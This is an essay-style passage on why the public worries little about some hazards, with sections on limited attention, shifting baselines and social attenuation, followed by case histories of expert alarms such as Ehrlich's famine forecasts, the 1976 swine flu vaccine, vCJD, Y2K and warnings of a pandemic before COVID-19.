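The evidence here has weakened. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that identifying a victim had only a small effect on average, and in 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect when they repeated one of the best-known later experiments. These studies also measured generosity toward strangers rather than fear for oneself. Large numbers of deaths can frighten people. In the Oregon studies, the number of deaths lay people imagined in a disastrous year helped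 explain why they worried so much about nuclear power. Numbing may apply mainly to deaths spread thinly over time and place.

Another explanation is that nobody intends the harm. In a 2006 newspaper essay, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that human brains evolved to watch for hostile intentions, moral offenses, immediate threats and sudden changes, and that global warming has none of these features. The essay did not report an experiment. In Sandman's experiment, homeowners found natural radon and industrial asbestos equally threatening, which counts against the part of Gilbert's argument about hostile intentions.

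Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, noted that the United States had spent more on the Iraq war than he expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost it, yet had done very little about climate change. He thought that people roughly weigh costs against benefits, but that several habits distort their judgment. They judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, neglect probability when a bad outcome is vivid, respond to outrage, and give little weight to the distant future. After September 11, all of these habits favored action against terrorism.

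The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, on television, and had an obvious culprit. Nearly every theory of alarm would have predicted the reaction, so comparing it with the reaction to climate change cannot show which causes of alarm matter. Sunstein did make a testable prediction that Americans would support major steps on climate change only if the costs seemed acceptably low or if new information, perhaps a striking incident, showed that they had much to gain fairly soon. The large climate law that Congress passed in 2022 fits the condition about cost, because it relied on subsidies for clean energy rather than a tax on carbon. But no Republican voted for it, which Sunstein's list of mental habits does not explain.

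### Limited worry or limited attention

Weber also drew on the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear reduces an old one. In an experiment she describes, Argentine farmers rated their worries from 0 to 10. When they received a forecast of a bad growing season, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (a correlation of about −0.5).

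COVID-19 allowed a much larger test because it gave everyone a new worry at about the same time. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reported that the share of Americans who called climate change the country's most important problem had fallen from 5 to 2 percent. The question measures priority rather than concern, so the drop may not mean that worry was running out. Someone who began to name COVID-19 instead could have been just as worried about climate change as before.

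*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. As COVID-19 cases rose, worry about terrorism also rose, while attention to it fell.

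British data show the same pattern. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* compared the same people's answers in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet British tweets about climate change became less common, according to The Psychologist.

A pandemic is an unusual test, though, because it may have made other scientific warnings more believable, and anxious people may give higher answers to every question about worry. Attention could also affect worry over a longer period. In experiments that CU Boulder describes, people rated a hazard as more severe after directing their attention to it a few times for a few seconds. Years of neglect might therefore make climate change seem milder, even though a few months did not. For now, the evidence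 favors the view that people's attention is limited, rather than their worry, and politicians and editors may notice attention first.

### Shifting baselines

Slow change is also hard to notice. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter posts to study which temperatures people found worth mentioning. People judged the weather against recent years rather than the distant past, and stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after repeated exposure. A later paper, *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, gives the adjustment period as about five years.

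A short calculation shows how much this hides. If people compare each year with the average of the previous $n$ years, and the climate warms by $r$ degrees a year, the warming they notice is

$$\text{perceived change} = r \times \frac{n+1}{2}$$

With $r$ at 0.02°C and $n$ at 5, each year seems only 0.06°C warmer than normal, which is far less than the ordinary variation in the weather. This is still true after 50 years, when the climate has warmed by a full degree. Moore and colleagues similarly concluded from climate projections that, against a baseline that moves like this, the unusual warmth is hard to distinguish from zero throughout this century.

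People's posts stayed just as negative in extreme temperatures that they no longer remarked on, so they had not grown comfortable with the heat. Posts are also an indirect measure of people's beliefs about the climate, and noticing the heat may not change those beliefs much. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a study of 1,605 survey respondents, people who had more record-breaking days in 2022 were more likely to think the year had been excessively hot, but their belief in climate change did not differ significantly.

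Gradual change is easy to overlook, but presenting the evidence differently can partly offset this. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), by Liu, Dubey and colleagues, reports an experiment on this effect. One of the researchers had noticed that residents of Princeton, New Jersey, missed skating on a local lake that no longer froze. In the experiment, people saw the climate history of a fictional town, either as a graph of winter temperatures or as a record of whether the lake froze each year. The two records had equally strong trends, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more ($d$ = 0.40). With a difference of that size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature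 had changed more.

A yes-or-no record seems to work by making a gradual trend look sudden. As winters warm, the lake freezes in most years, then in some, then hardly ever, and people see a sudden break. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report such a break and agreed more closely on when it happened. The data are accurate but the break is an illusion, so a communicator who uses it relies on one misperception to correct another. The experiments measured how people judged a graph of an invented town. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves the question of whether such graphs lead to action to later research.

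### Social attenuation and hidden hazards

These explanations all concern individual psychology. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) added the people and institutions that pass information along. News of a hazard travels from scientists through agencies, journalists, cultural groups and friends, and each of these "stations" can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. Society's response can then do the same. When this process makes a hazard seem smaller than technical assessments indicate, researchers call it social attenuation.

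In a 1991 essay, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson sorted "hidden hazards" into five types according to why they go unnoticed. Global elusive hazards, such as climate change, build up slowly and cross borders. Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values lead people to excuse the harm or exaggerate the benefits. Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society, whom the majority seldom meets. Amplification-driven hazards do much of their damage through secondary effects that ordinary risk assessments leave out. Value-threatening hazards come from technologies that change ways of life faster than institutions can adapt.

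The typology usefully shows that a hazard can be obvious to its victims and hidden from everyone else, which no theory about slow change would predict. But it fits radon badly. Radon is local, its victims include many well-off homeowners, and the stations in New Jersey were not obviously playing it down. Newspapers covered radon heavily enough for homeowners to keep files of clippings. If attenuation happened there, it probably happened among neighbors who did not want to hear about radon because of house prices.

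Testing the wider theory is difficult. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped an event's social and economic impact. Yet a hazard that kills people quietly may never produce an "event" for researchers to study, so a sample like this is better suited to studying exaggerated risks than neglected ones. The theory also tends to explain cases after the fact, without specifying in advance which stations will amplify a given hazard and which will mute it. Nor does it predict which names will frighten people. Weber cites research in which people feared "mad cow disease" more than the same illness under its scientific name, and dull names may also make drug resistance less alarming.

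### When calm is reasonable

Perhaps some of this calm needs no special explanation. Finding out about a hazard takes time, and economists use the term rational inattention for ignoring information that costs more to absorb than it is worth. It pays a person to study a hazard only if

$$p \times B > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person's response changes the outcome, $B$ is the benefit if it does, and $c$ is the cost of paying attention. For climate change, $p$ is close to zero for almost everyone. Kahan's theory of identity-protective reasoning starts from the same fact. Someone could believe that a catastrophe was likely and still have no selfish reason to read about it.

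Radon is a good test of whether people worry more about hazards they can do something about, because a household can deal with it alone. The 1990 polls suggest they don't, since nearly three times as many Americans called climate change very serious as called radon very serious. Behavior is a fairer test than polls, because people can call a hazard serious without acting on it, and the great majority of households had not tested their homes for radon by 1990.

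Whether those households were wrong depends on whether the people in them smoked. About 6 percent of American homes exceed the EPA's action level for radon. On Darby's European figures, living at that level adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to a lifelong nonsmoker's chance of dying of lung cancer by age 75 and about 2.4 points to a smoker's. If repairs removed all the added risk, testing would save the life of about one nonsmoker in 17,000 and one smoker in 700. Since a kit costs only a few dollars, skipping the test is probably a mistake for a smoker, but not obviously one for a nonsmoker.

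Rational inattention can explain why people don't study a hazard, but not why they worry about some hazards they cannot control and ignore others. The public has closely followed nuclear power and terrorism, although one person can do as little about either as about the climate. The idea also gives nobody a reason to believe that a danger is small. If each person sensibly leaves a problem to others, governments may feel no pressure to solve it.

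### What predicts behavior

Researchers usually measure what people think or say they would do. *Know Your Stripes* cites many studies in which people who saw a greater environmental risk were more willing to act on it. But willingness is limited evidence that people will act. In the Ohio radon experiment, a video on local risk convinced undecided homeowners that they should test but did not get them to order kits.

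Learning from experience is the explanation best supported by evidence from real decisions. Hertwig's students played for only small sums of money. Justin Gallagher, an economist, found in 2014 that American communities bought about 9 percent more flood insurance in the year after a flood, then gradually let it lapse, with sales returning to normal within about nine years, even though the long-run risk of flooding had hardly changed. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with places that had. This suggests that descriptions of a recent disaster nearby can also move people to act.

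Limited attention probably affects behavior too, but the COVID-19 studies measured posts, news and survey answers rather than the precautions people took. The evidence for numbing comes mostly from donations, and the shifting-baseline studies have not linked what people notice to what they do.

Weber also describes a single action bias. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change their farming methods, protect themselves against price changes, or lobby the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. She thinks a single step removes the feeling of danger, whether or not it removes much of the danger. A more ordinary explanation is that a farmer who can store grain may have less need for crop insurance. Her account better fits American shoppers, who gave up CFC sprays in the 1970s and then lost interest, although other uses of CFCs kept growing.

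## Expert alarms that proved overstated or did not come true, 1968 to 2010

Public calm is a mistake only if the warning is right, and some expert warnings have been badly wrong. Strictly, a warning is a false alarm only if the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted on the warning. This is hard to check, because when a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it or it may always have been unlikely.

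### The population bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his research on butterflies, predicted in his May 1968 paperback *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also predicted that the world's death rate would rise substantially.

His argument rested on doubling times. A population that grows at a steady rate $r$ doubles in $t$ years, where

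$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{r}$$

Ehrlich estimated that the world's population would double in 37 years, a growth rate of about 1.9 percent a year, and that the populations of poor countries would double in roughly 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, power and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. Ehrlich thought the outcome would probably be clear within nine years.

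He was nearly right about population, which doubled from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. But harvests grew faster, and the world's death rate fell. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million people rather than hundreds of millions. Until the 1960s, famines had often killed more than 10 million people a decade, according to bne IntelliNews' *Famines kill far fewer people than they used to* (2025), while those from 2020 to 2023 killed just over a million. The number of famines has fallen less sharply than the number of deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about five new famines a decade before 1950 and about four since.

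The usual explanation is the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to poor countries. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* argues that people often overemphasize food per person, and that other factors, including better health, also mattered. Ehrlich may therefore have misjudged what causes famines as well as how fast harvests could grow. The worst famine of his lifetime, in China from 1959 to 1961, resulted mainly from government policy.

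Ehrlich's warning did little to change the outcome. India was already importing high-yield Mexican wheat seed before his book appeared, although similar earlier warnings had helped raise money for crop research. In any case, Ehrlich had said that the famines would come despite any crash program, so a successful program counts against his forecast.

More scientists shared Paul Ehrlich's worry than his forecast. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) notes that Norman Borlaug, a leader of the Green Revolution, called that revolution only a temporary reprieve in his 1970 Nobel lecture. But Barry Commoner, another prominent biologist, thought faulty technology was the main environmental problem. The public was hardly calmer than the experts. Smithsonian Magazine reports that readers ignored *The Population Bomb* at first but eventually bought millions of copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The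 Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

The alarm also contributed to harm. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) writes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilization campaign in India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized about 8 million people, many of them under duress. The government had its own reasons and many foreign advisers, so the influence of Ehrlich's book is hard to trace.

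Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, never accepted that he had been too gloomy. In 2009 he called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic", citing climate change and pollution, which are real problems but different from the famines he had predicted.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that raw materials would become cheaper as people found new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 he challenged anyone who disagreed to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If $P_i$ is the price of metal $i$ after inflation, the amount due in 1990 was

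$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} 200\left(\frac{P_i^{1990}}{P_i^{1980}} - 1\right)$$

in dollars, payable by Simon if positive and by Ehrlich if negative. The sum came to −576.07, which means the metals had lost nearly 58 percent of their real value. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed Ehrlich's bet over the whole twentieth century to test whether his loss proves that resources are not running out, as many people have claimed. In their 2009 draft, they found that Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 possible ten-year bets starting between 1900 and 1997, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. He would also have won 59 percent of the 25-year bets. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

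Simon was therefore lucky in his dates, but these results do not show that Ehrlich was right. The 98 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. A gain of 10.5 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which is small for a period when the world's use of metals grew enormously.

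Metal prices were also a poor test of the original dispute. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of everything is left. They show even less about famine. Few people remember another bet, which Meadows pointed out in a column. Within months of Ehrlich's payment, a skeptic paid James Hansen $100 after losing a bet about record temperatures.

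### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, describe the alarm that followed, relying partly on a 1978 government study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, a Danish environmental researcher, not the climate scientist.)

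Experts had several reasons to expect a pandemic. New strains typically appeared at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next. One theory held that major epidemics occurred about every 11 years, which pointed to the late 1970s, and another held that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. As far as anyone knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March a panel of leading scientists voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

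There was less agreement than the vote suggested. One member of the government's vaccine committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) thought distribution would then take too long. British researchers infected six volunteers and saw only minor symptoms in four. Officials also made the warning more definite as it moved up the government. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

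The public was calmer than the experts. Only about half of Americans told Gallup they intended to get the vaccine, and about 40 million of 200 million got it before the CDC stopped the program in December. By then the agency had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The rate was one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among unvaccinated people. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in damages.

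The vaccine did not prevent a pandemic, because swine flu did not return that winter anywhere in the world, including countries that vaccinated nobody. This makes it an unusually clear false alarm. It does not follow that the decision was foolish. If a program costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth starting when the probability $p$ of the disaster satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, so a $135 million program was worth starting if the chance of a pandemic was more than about 2 to 3.5 percent. The threshold was actually somewhat higher, because no vaccine would have prevented the whole loss and nobody had budgeted for the side effects. But a government that always followed this rule would start many programs that turned out to be unnecessary. A better criticism is that officials barely considered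 storing the vaccine, which would have kept much of the protection and avoided the paralysis.

### Worst cases mistaken for forecasts

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had a new brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), and had probably caught it by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". vCJD was always fatal, and millions of people had eaten the beef.

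Nobody knew how long variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, took to develop, so its eventual toll was almost impossible to estimate. A handful of early cases could mean that few people were infected and fell ill quickly, or that a great many were infected and these were the first to fall ill. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated that as few as 75 or as many as 80,000 people would get the disease. Three years later a team led by Azra Ghani put the upper limit at 136,000 deaths.

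Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and then declined, and the long-incubation scenarios became less plausible each year. By 2003 Ghani's team expected about 40 more deaths, based on the known cases alone. The British toll stands at 178. The 1997 range was correct but too wide to be much use. People who remember only its upper end may think the scientists predicted that many deaths, but they did not.

Experts disagreed about the risk from beef before 1996. A few scientists warned about it, while ministers said beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. After the 1996 announcement the public was alarmed, and beef sales collapsed. The bans on risky cattle parts and older cattle surely protected people later, but they cannot explain most of the difference between the projected 80,000 cases and the actual 178, because the projections mainly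 concerned people who had already eaten infected meat.

More people may also fall ill with variant CJD. A 2013 survey found the abnormal protein in 16 of 32,441 stored appendixes, which suggests that about 30,000 people in Britain carry it. Nearly everyone who has fallen ill had a genetic type found in about 40 percent of the population. People with other types may take decades longer to become ill, or may never do so. Hansen and Tickner class this alarm as undecided.

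In 2009, early reports from Mexico suggested that an H1N1 influenza virus was dangerous, and in June the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In July, British officials published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths for planning, but newspapers reported it as a forecast. Britain counted 457 deaths from the pandemic.

The following June, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted a report by the British politician Paul Flynn that accused health authorities of wasting public money, causing unjustified fear and hiding their advisers' links to drug companies. A WHO review chaired by Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 program, found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, but it faulted the agency for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for never measuring severity properly.

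Experts were right that an influenza pandemic had begun in 2009, so calling it a false alarm goes too far, but they were slow to say that it was mild. Laboratories confirmed only a small fraction of the deaths. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the pandemic killed about 284,000 people in its first year, with a range from about 150,000 to 575,000. That is close to the toll of ordinary seasonal influenza, but about 80 percent of those who died in the pandemic were under 65, whereas most seasonal victims are elderly. Vaccination cannot explain why the toll was not higher, because in many countries most doses arrived around or after the autumn peak. The public was calmer than the experts, at least in its behavior. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used fewer than 6 million.

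### Oil smoke and global cooling

Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could damage harvests across South Asia. He had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, which relied on the same mechanism. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, it can spread widely and shade the ground for months.

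Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could reach the stratosphere and damage harvests in Asia. In early 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke blocked the midday sun in parts of the Gulf and cooled the land beneath it by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asian harvests were not harmed. Researchers who flew through the plume that spring found that it stayed fairly low and contained less soot than some had feared. Crews put out the last fire in November, but Sagan had expected the damage well before then, so their work does not explain why it never came.

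Other scientists had disagreed from the start. Some atmospheric modelers expected only regional effects, and the physicist Fred Singer argued against Sagan on television, saying that rain would remove the smoke within days. In a later book, Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes. Most people who heard the forecast were preoccupied with the war. Only a small group of scientists held this view, so the case provides little evidence of how well experts judge a hazard when they agree.

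"Global cooling" is an even weaker example, because most climate scientists never predicted it. Northern temperatures had fallen slightly since the 1940s, and a few researchers thought that haze from burning fuel might reflect enough sunlight to outweigh the warming from carbon dioxide. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The myth of the 1970s global cooling scientific consensus*, found that some popular articles and books had blurred timescales to suggest that an ice age could soon begin. They counted 7 journal papers that supported cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that were neutral, over a period that Skeptical Science's *What 1970s science said about global cooling* gives as 1965 to 1979. The count rules out a cooling consensus that later reversed, though it does not measure scientists' confidence, and few climate scientists in the 1970s were very confident.

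### The millennium bug

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers agreed that the fault, known as Y2K, was real and widespread, but they disagreed about its consequences. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. The American public was calmer, and by December 1999 most people told Gallup they expected only minor problems. American organizations spent about $100 billion on repairs, according to a government estimate.

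The Y2K bug caused very few problems. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 of them received the wrong results for Down syndrome screening.

Programmers tend to say that the Y2K repairs worked. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, because countries, schools and small firms that had done little also had few problems. This comparison is strong evidence against the worst predictions, but it understates the value of the repairs. A small Italian firm that did nothing could still benefit from software that an American company had fixed, and the countries that prepared least often depended least on computers. Some firms could also wait and fix a fault cheaply after it appeared, but waiting would have been reckless for a bank or a power grid. The repairs were probably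 necessary for the most important systems but not for many others, and nobody can say how much of the $100 billion spent was needed.

The same difficulty affects any warning that leads to action. People should judge it by what would have happened if everyone had ignored it, but they can observe only what did happen. With swine flu, they could look at countries that had not vaccinated. There is only one atmosphere, so scientists have no such comparison for ozone and must rely on models and measurements of chlorine.

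### How common are false alarms?

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, to count the false alarms among them. They classed an alarm as false only if it had led a government to regulate and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. A later chapter for the European Environment Agency lists all 88 cases.

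| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American corn. The real risks include ozone depletion, radon and global warming, which critics had dismissed and which appear earlier in this history.

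Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the review labeled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, and that its criteria could give the same label to a risk that did not exist. The definition of a false alarm also favors people who raise alarms, because it excludes mistaken claims that no government acted on. One such claim was that a measles vaccine caused autism, which led British parents to refuse the vaccine. Ehrlich's famine predictions would be excluded for a similar reason.

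The 88 cases are alarms that somebody had already attacked, so even if every verdict were right, 4 in 88 would not be the chance that a new warning is false. Leaving out the undecided and awkward cases gives 4 false alarms and 28 real risks, or one false alarm in eight, but that figure has the same flaw. The cases also mostly involve chemicals, foods and medical products, so they provide little evidence about predictions of mass death.

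The sociologist Allan Mazur found a much higher figure in a fairer sample, 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often true than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that the press had promoted heavily were no more or less likely to be true.

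In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe made since 1970. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the forecasts had passed their dates by the end of 2020, and all 48 had failed. On average, forecasts put the catastrophe about 20 years away, whether they were made before 2000 or later.

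This record is damning for the forecasters but hard to turn into a probability. If each forecast had independently had a 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all 48 would fail is

$$0.9^{48} \approx 0.006$$

If the forecasts were independent, the forecasters were almost certainly wrong more than 90 percent of the time. But the forecasts were not independent, because the same people often repeated a failed prediction with a new date. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people can only ever observe a forecast of human extinction failing, however great the danger was. This problem does not apply to predictions of famine or flooded cities, because many people would have survived to see them come true.

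The forecasts were also unrepresentative of what scientists thought. Of those made by scientists, 81 percent mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of the rest. Forecasts that mentioned it were less visible online, so the public hears more from less careful forecasters.

### Simon and Wildavsky

Simon had made a similar complaint in *Science* in 1980, in an article about an "oversupply of false bad news". He thought journalists prefer bad news because it sells and researchers find it easier to raise money for a problem that sounds urgent. He also argued that predicted shortages fail to arrive because scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find new supplies, use less or invent substitutes until the price is lower than it was before the shortage.

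Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, was more concerned with the cost of precautions. In Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, he argued that wealth protects health, so a rule that makes a country poorer can kill people even if it removes a hazard. Since nobody can foresee most dangers, he thought societies should build up general resources for coping with them instead of spending heavily against each predicted disaster. For *But Is It True?* (1995), he and his students traced environmental scares to the original research and judged most of them baseless or exaggerated.

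Much of this is persuasive about famine, metals and the worst Y2K predictions. But Wildavsky also thought acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests and lakes, and a federal assessment a year after his book found damage to sensitive mountain forests. He doubted global warming too. Critics of alarm can evidently also be overconfident. And the better health of rich countries does not show that any particular precaution causes more deaths than it prevents, which depends on how much the precaution costs.

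Simon's theory works best for things that people buy and sell. A miner who finds more copper gets paid for it, and a manufacturer who uses less copper saves money. Nobody owns the ozone layer, so its loss did not make CFCs more expensive.

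## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

Markets do little to encourage protection against pandemics either, because a drug company earns nothing from a vaccine that nobody turns out to need. Health ministers get little credit for preventing an outbreak, and the influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009 had given politicians a reason to discount the next one. Specialists kept warning anyway, and by the autumn of 2019 they had described much of what would happen in the COVID-19 pandemic.

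### Warnings from 1992 to 2019

In 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Emerging Infections*. The committee's chairmen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the virologist Robert Shope, worried that many doctors and officials thought vaccines and antibiotics had largely beaten infectious disease. The committee argued that air travel, changes in land use and the decline of public health services were giving microbes new opportunities to spread, and it called for better disease surveillance in the United States and abroad. It did not try to predict which microbe would emerge next.

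SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped it in July 2003, mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The following year Christophe Fraser and colleagues explained why this had worked. Let $R_0$ be the number of people whom each patient infects when nobody is immune, and $\theta$ the share of those infections that happen before or without symptoms. If every patient goes into perfect isolation at the first symptom, only that share remains, and the outbreak dies out when

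$$R_0\,\theta < 1$$

Each SARS patient infected about three others on average, but less than 11 percent of transmission happened before symptoms, so a patient infected at most about 0.3 people before falling ill. Early COVID-19 patients infected a similar number in total, but people without symptoms probably caused around half of infections, or about 1.5 per case. Isolating the sick could not have stopped COVID-19, because each case would still have led to more than one other. People who expected it to behave like SARS were therefore likely to be too calm.

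The next scare was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed six of the 18 people known to have caught it in Hong Kong in 1997. From 2003 it spread through poultry in Asia. It killed more than half of the people confirmed to have it, though it rarely passed between people. In September 2005 David Nabarro, who had just taken charge of the United Nations' response, said that an influenza pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people. Two months later President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and over the next year Congress provided about $6 billion, much of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs.

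Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. In a talk in March 2015, Bill Gates said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would probably be a virus rather than a war. In 2017 a working group convened by the World Bank described a cycle of "panic and neglect" in which governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest once it is over. The group estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for about $1 per person a year or less.

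That is very little compared with the damage. The economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put the average loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, spread over the years with a pandemic and the years without. A dollar for each of the world's 7.5 billion people at the time would have paid for itself if it reduced that loss by

$$\frac{7.5}{500} = 1.5\%$$

Most of the $500 billion, however, is the value the economists put on lives. Lost income makes up roughly $80 billion, and if only that counts, the necessary reduction is about 9 percent. That still seems achievable, but nobody had measured how much loss a dollar spent on preparedness prevents.

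In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. On October 18 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, held an exercise in New York called Event 201. Officials and executives responded to an imaginary coronavirus that passed from pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The designers modeled the virus on SARS but let people with mild symptoms spread it.

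Within weeks of the exercise, people in Wuhan were catching a real coronavirus. Conspiracy theorists later treated the exercise as proof of a plot, but after SARS a coronavirus was an obvious choice for the scenario. The imagined death tolls were also several times higher than the roughly 15 million excess deaths that WHO has estimated COVID-19 caused in 2020 and 2021.

### Public concern and government neglect

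Polls often found a good deal of public concern about infectious disease. *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat*, a Pew report by Poushter and Fagan (2020), found that 79 percent of Americans called it a major threat in March 2020, up from 52 percent during the Ebola epidemic in 2014. In 2016, when the Zika virus was spreading in the Americas, Pew's figure was about 60 percent.

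Some of the worry about Ebola in 2014 fit the usual pattern, in which the public fears a hazard more than experts do. In a Harvard poll that August, about a quarter of Americans feared that they or a family member would catch Ebola within a year. Only two people ever caught it in the United States, both nurses who had treated the same patient.

Public concern just before COVID-19 is harder to establish, because pollsters had turned to other topics. Pew Research Center's *Climate change still seen as the top global threat* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 27,612 people in 26 countries. Respondents rated eight threats, including climate change, cyberattacks and ISIS, but infectious disease was not on the list. The survey therefore cannot show that people ranked pandemics low, though the omission suggests that the people who write such lists were not thinking about pandemics.

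Business and political leaders' concern about infectious disease also rose and fell with outbreaks. Each year the World Economic Forum asks several hundred of them, along with academics and other specialists, to rate about 30 global risks. In the report published in January 2015, while Ebola was still spreading, infectious disease ranked second for potential impact. In 2019 and 2020 it ranked tenth for impact and was outside the top ten for likelihood. The 2020 report came out on January 15, after the virus that causes COVID-19 had reached Thailand.

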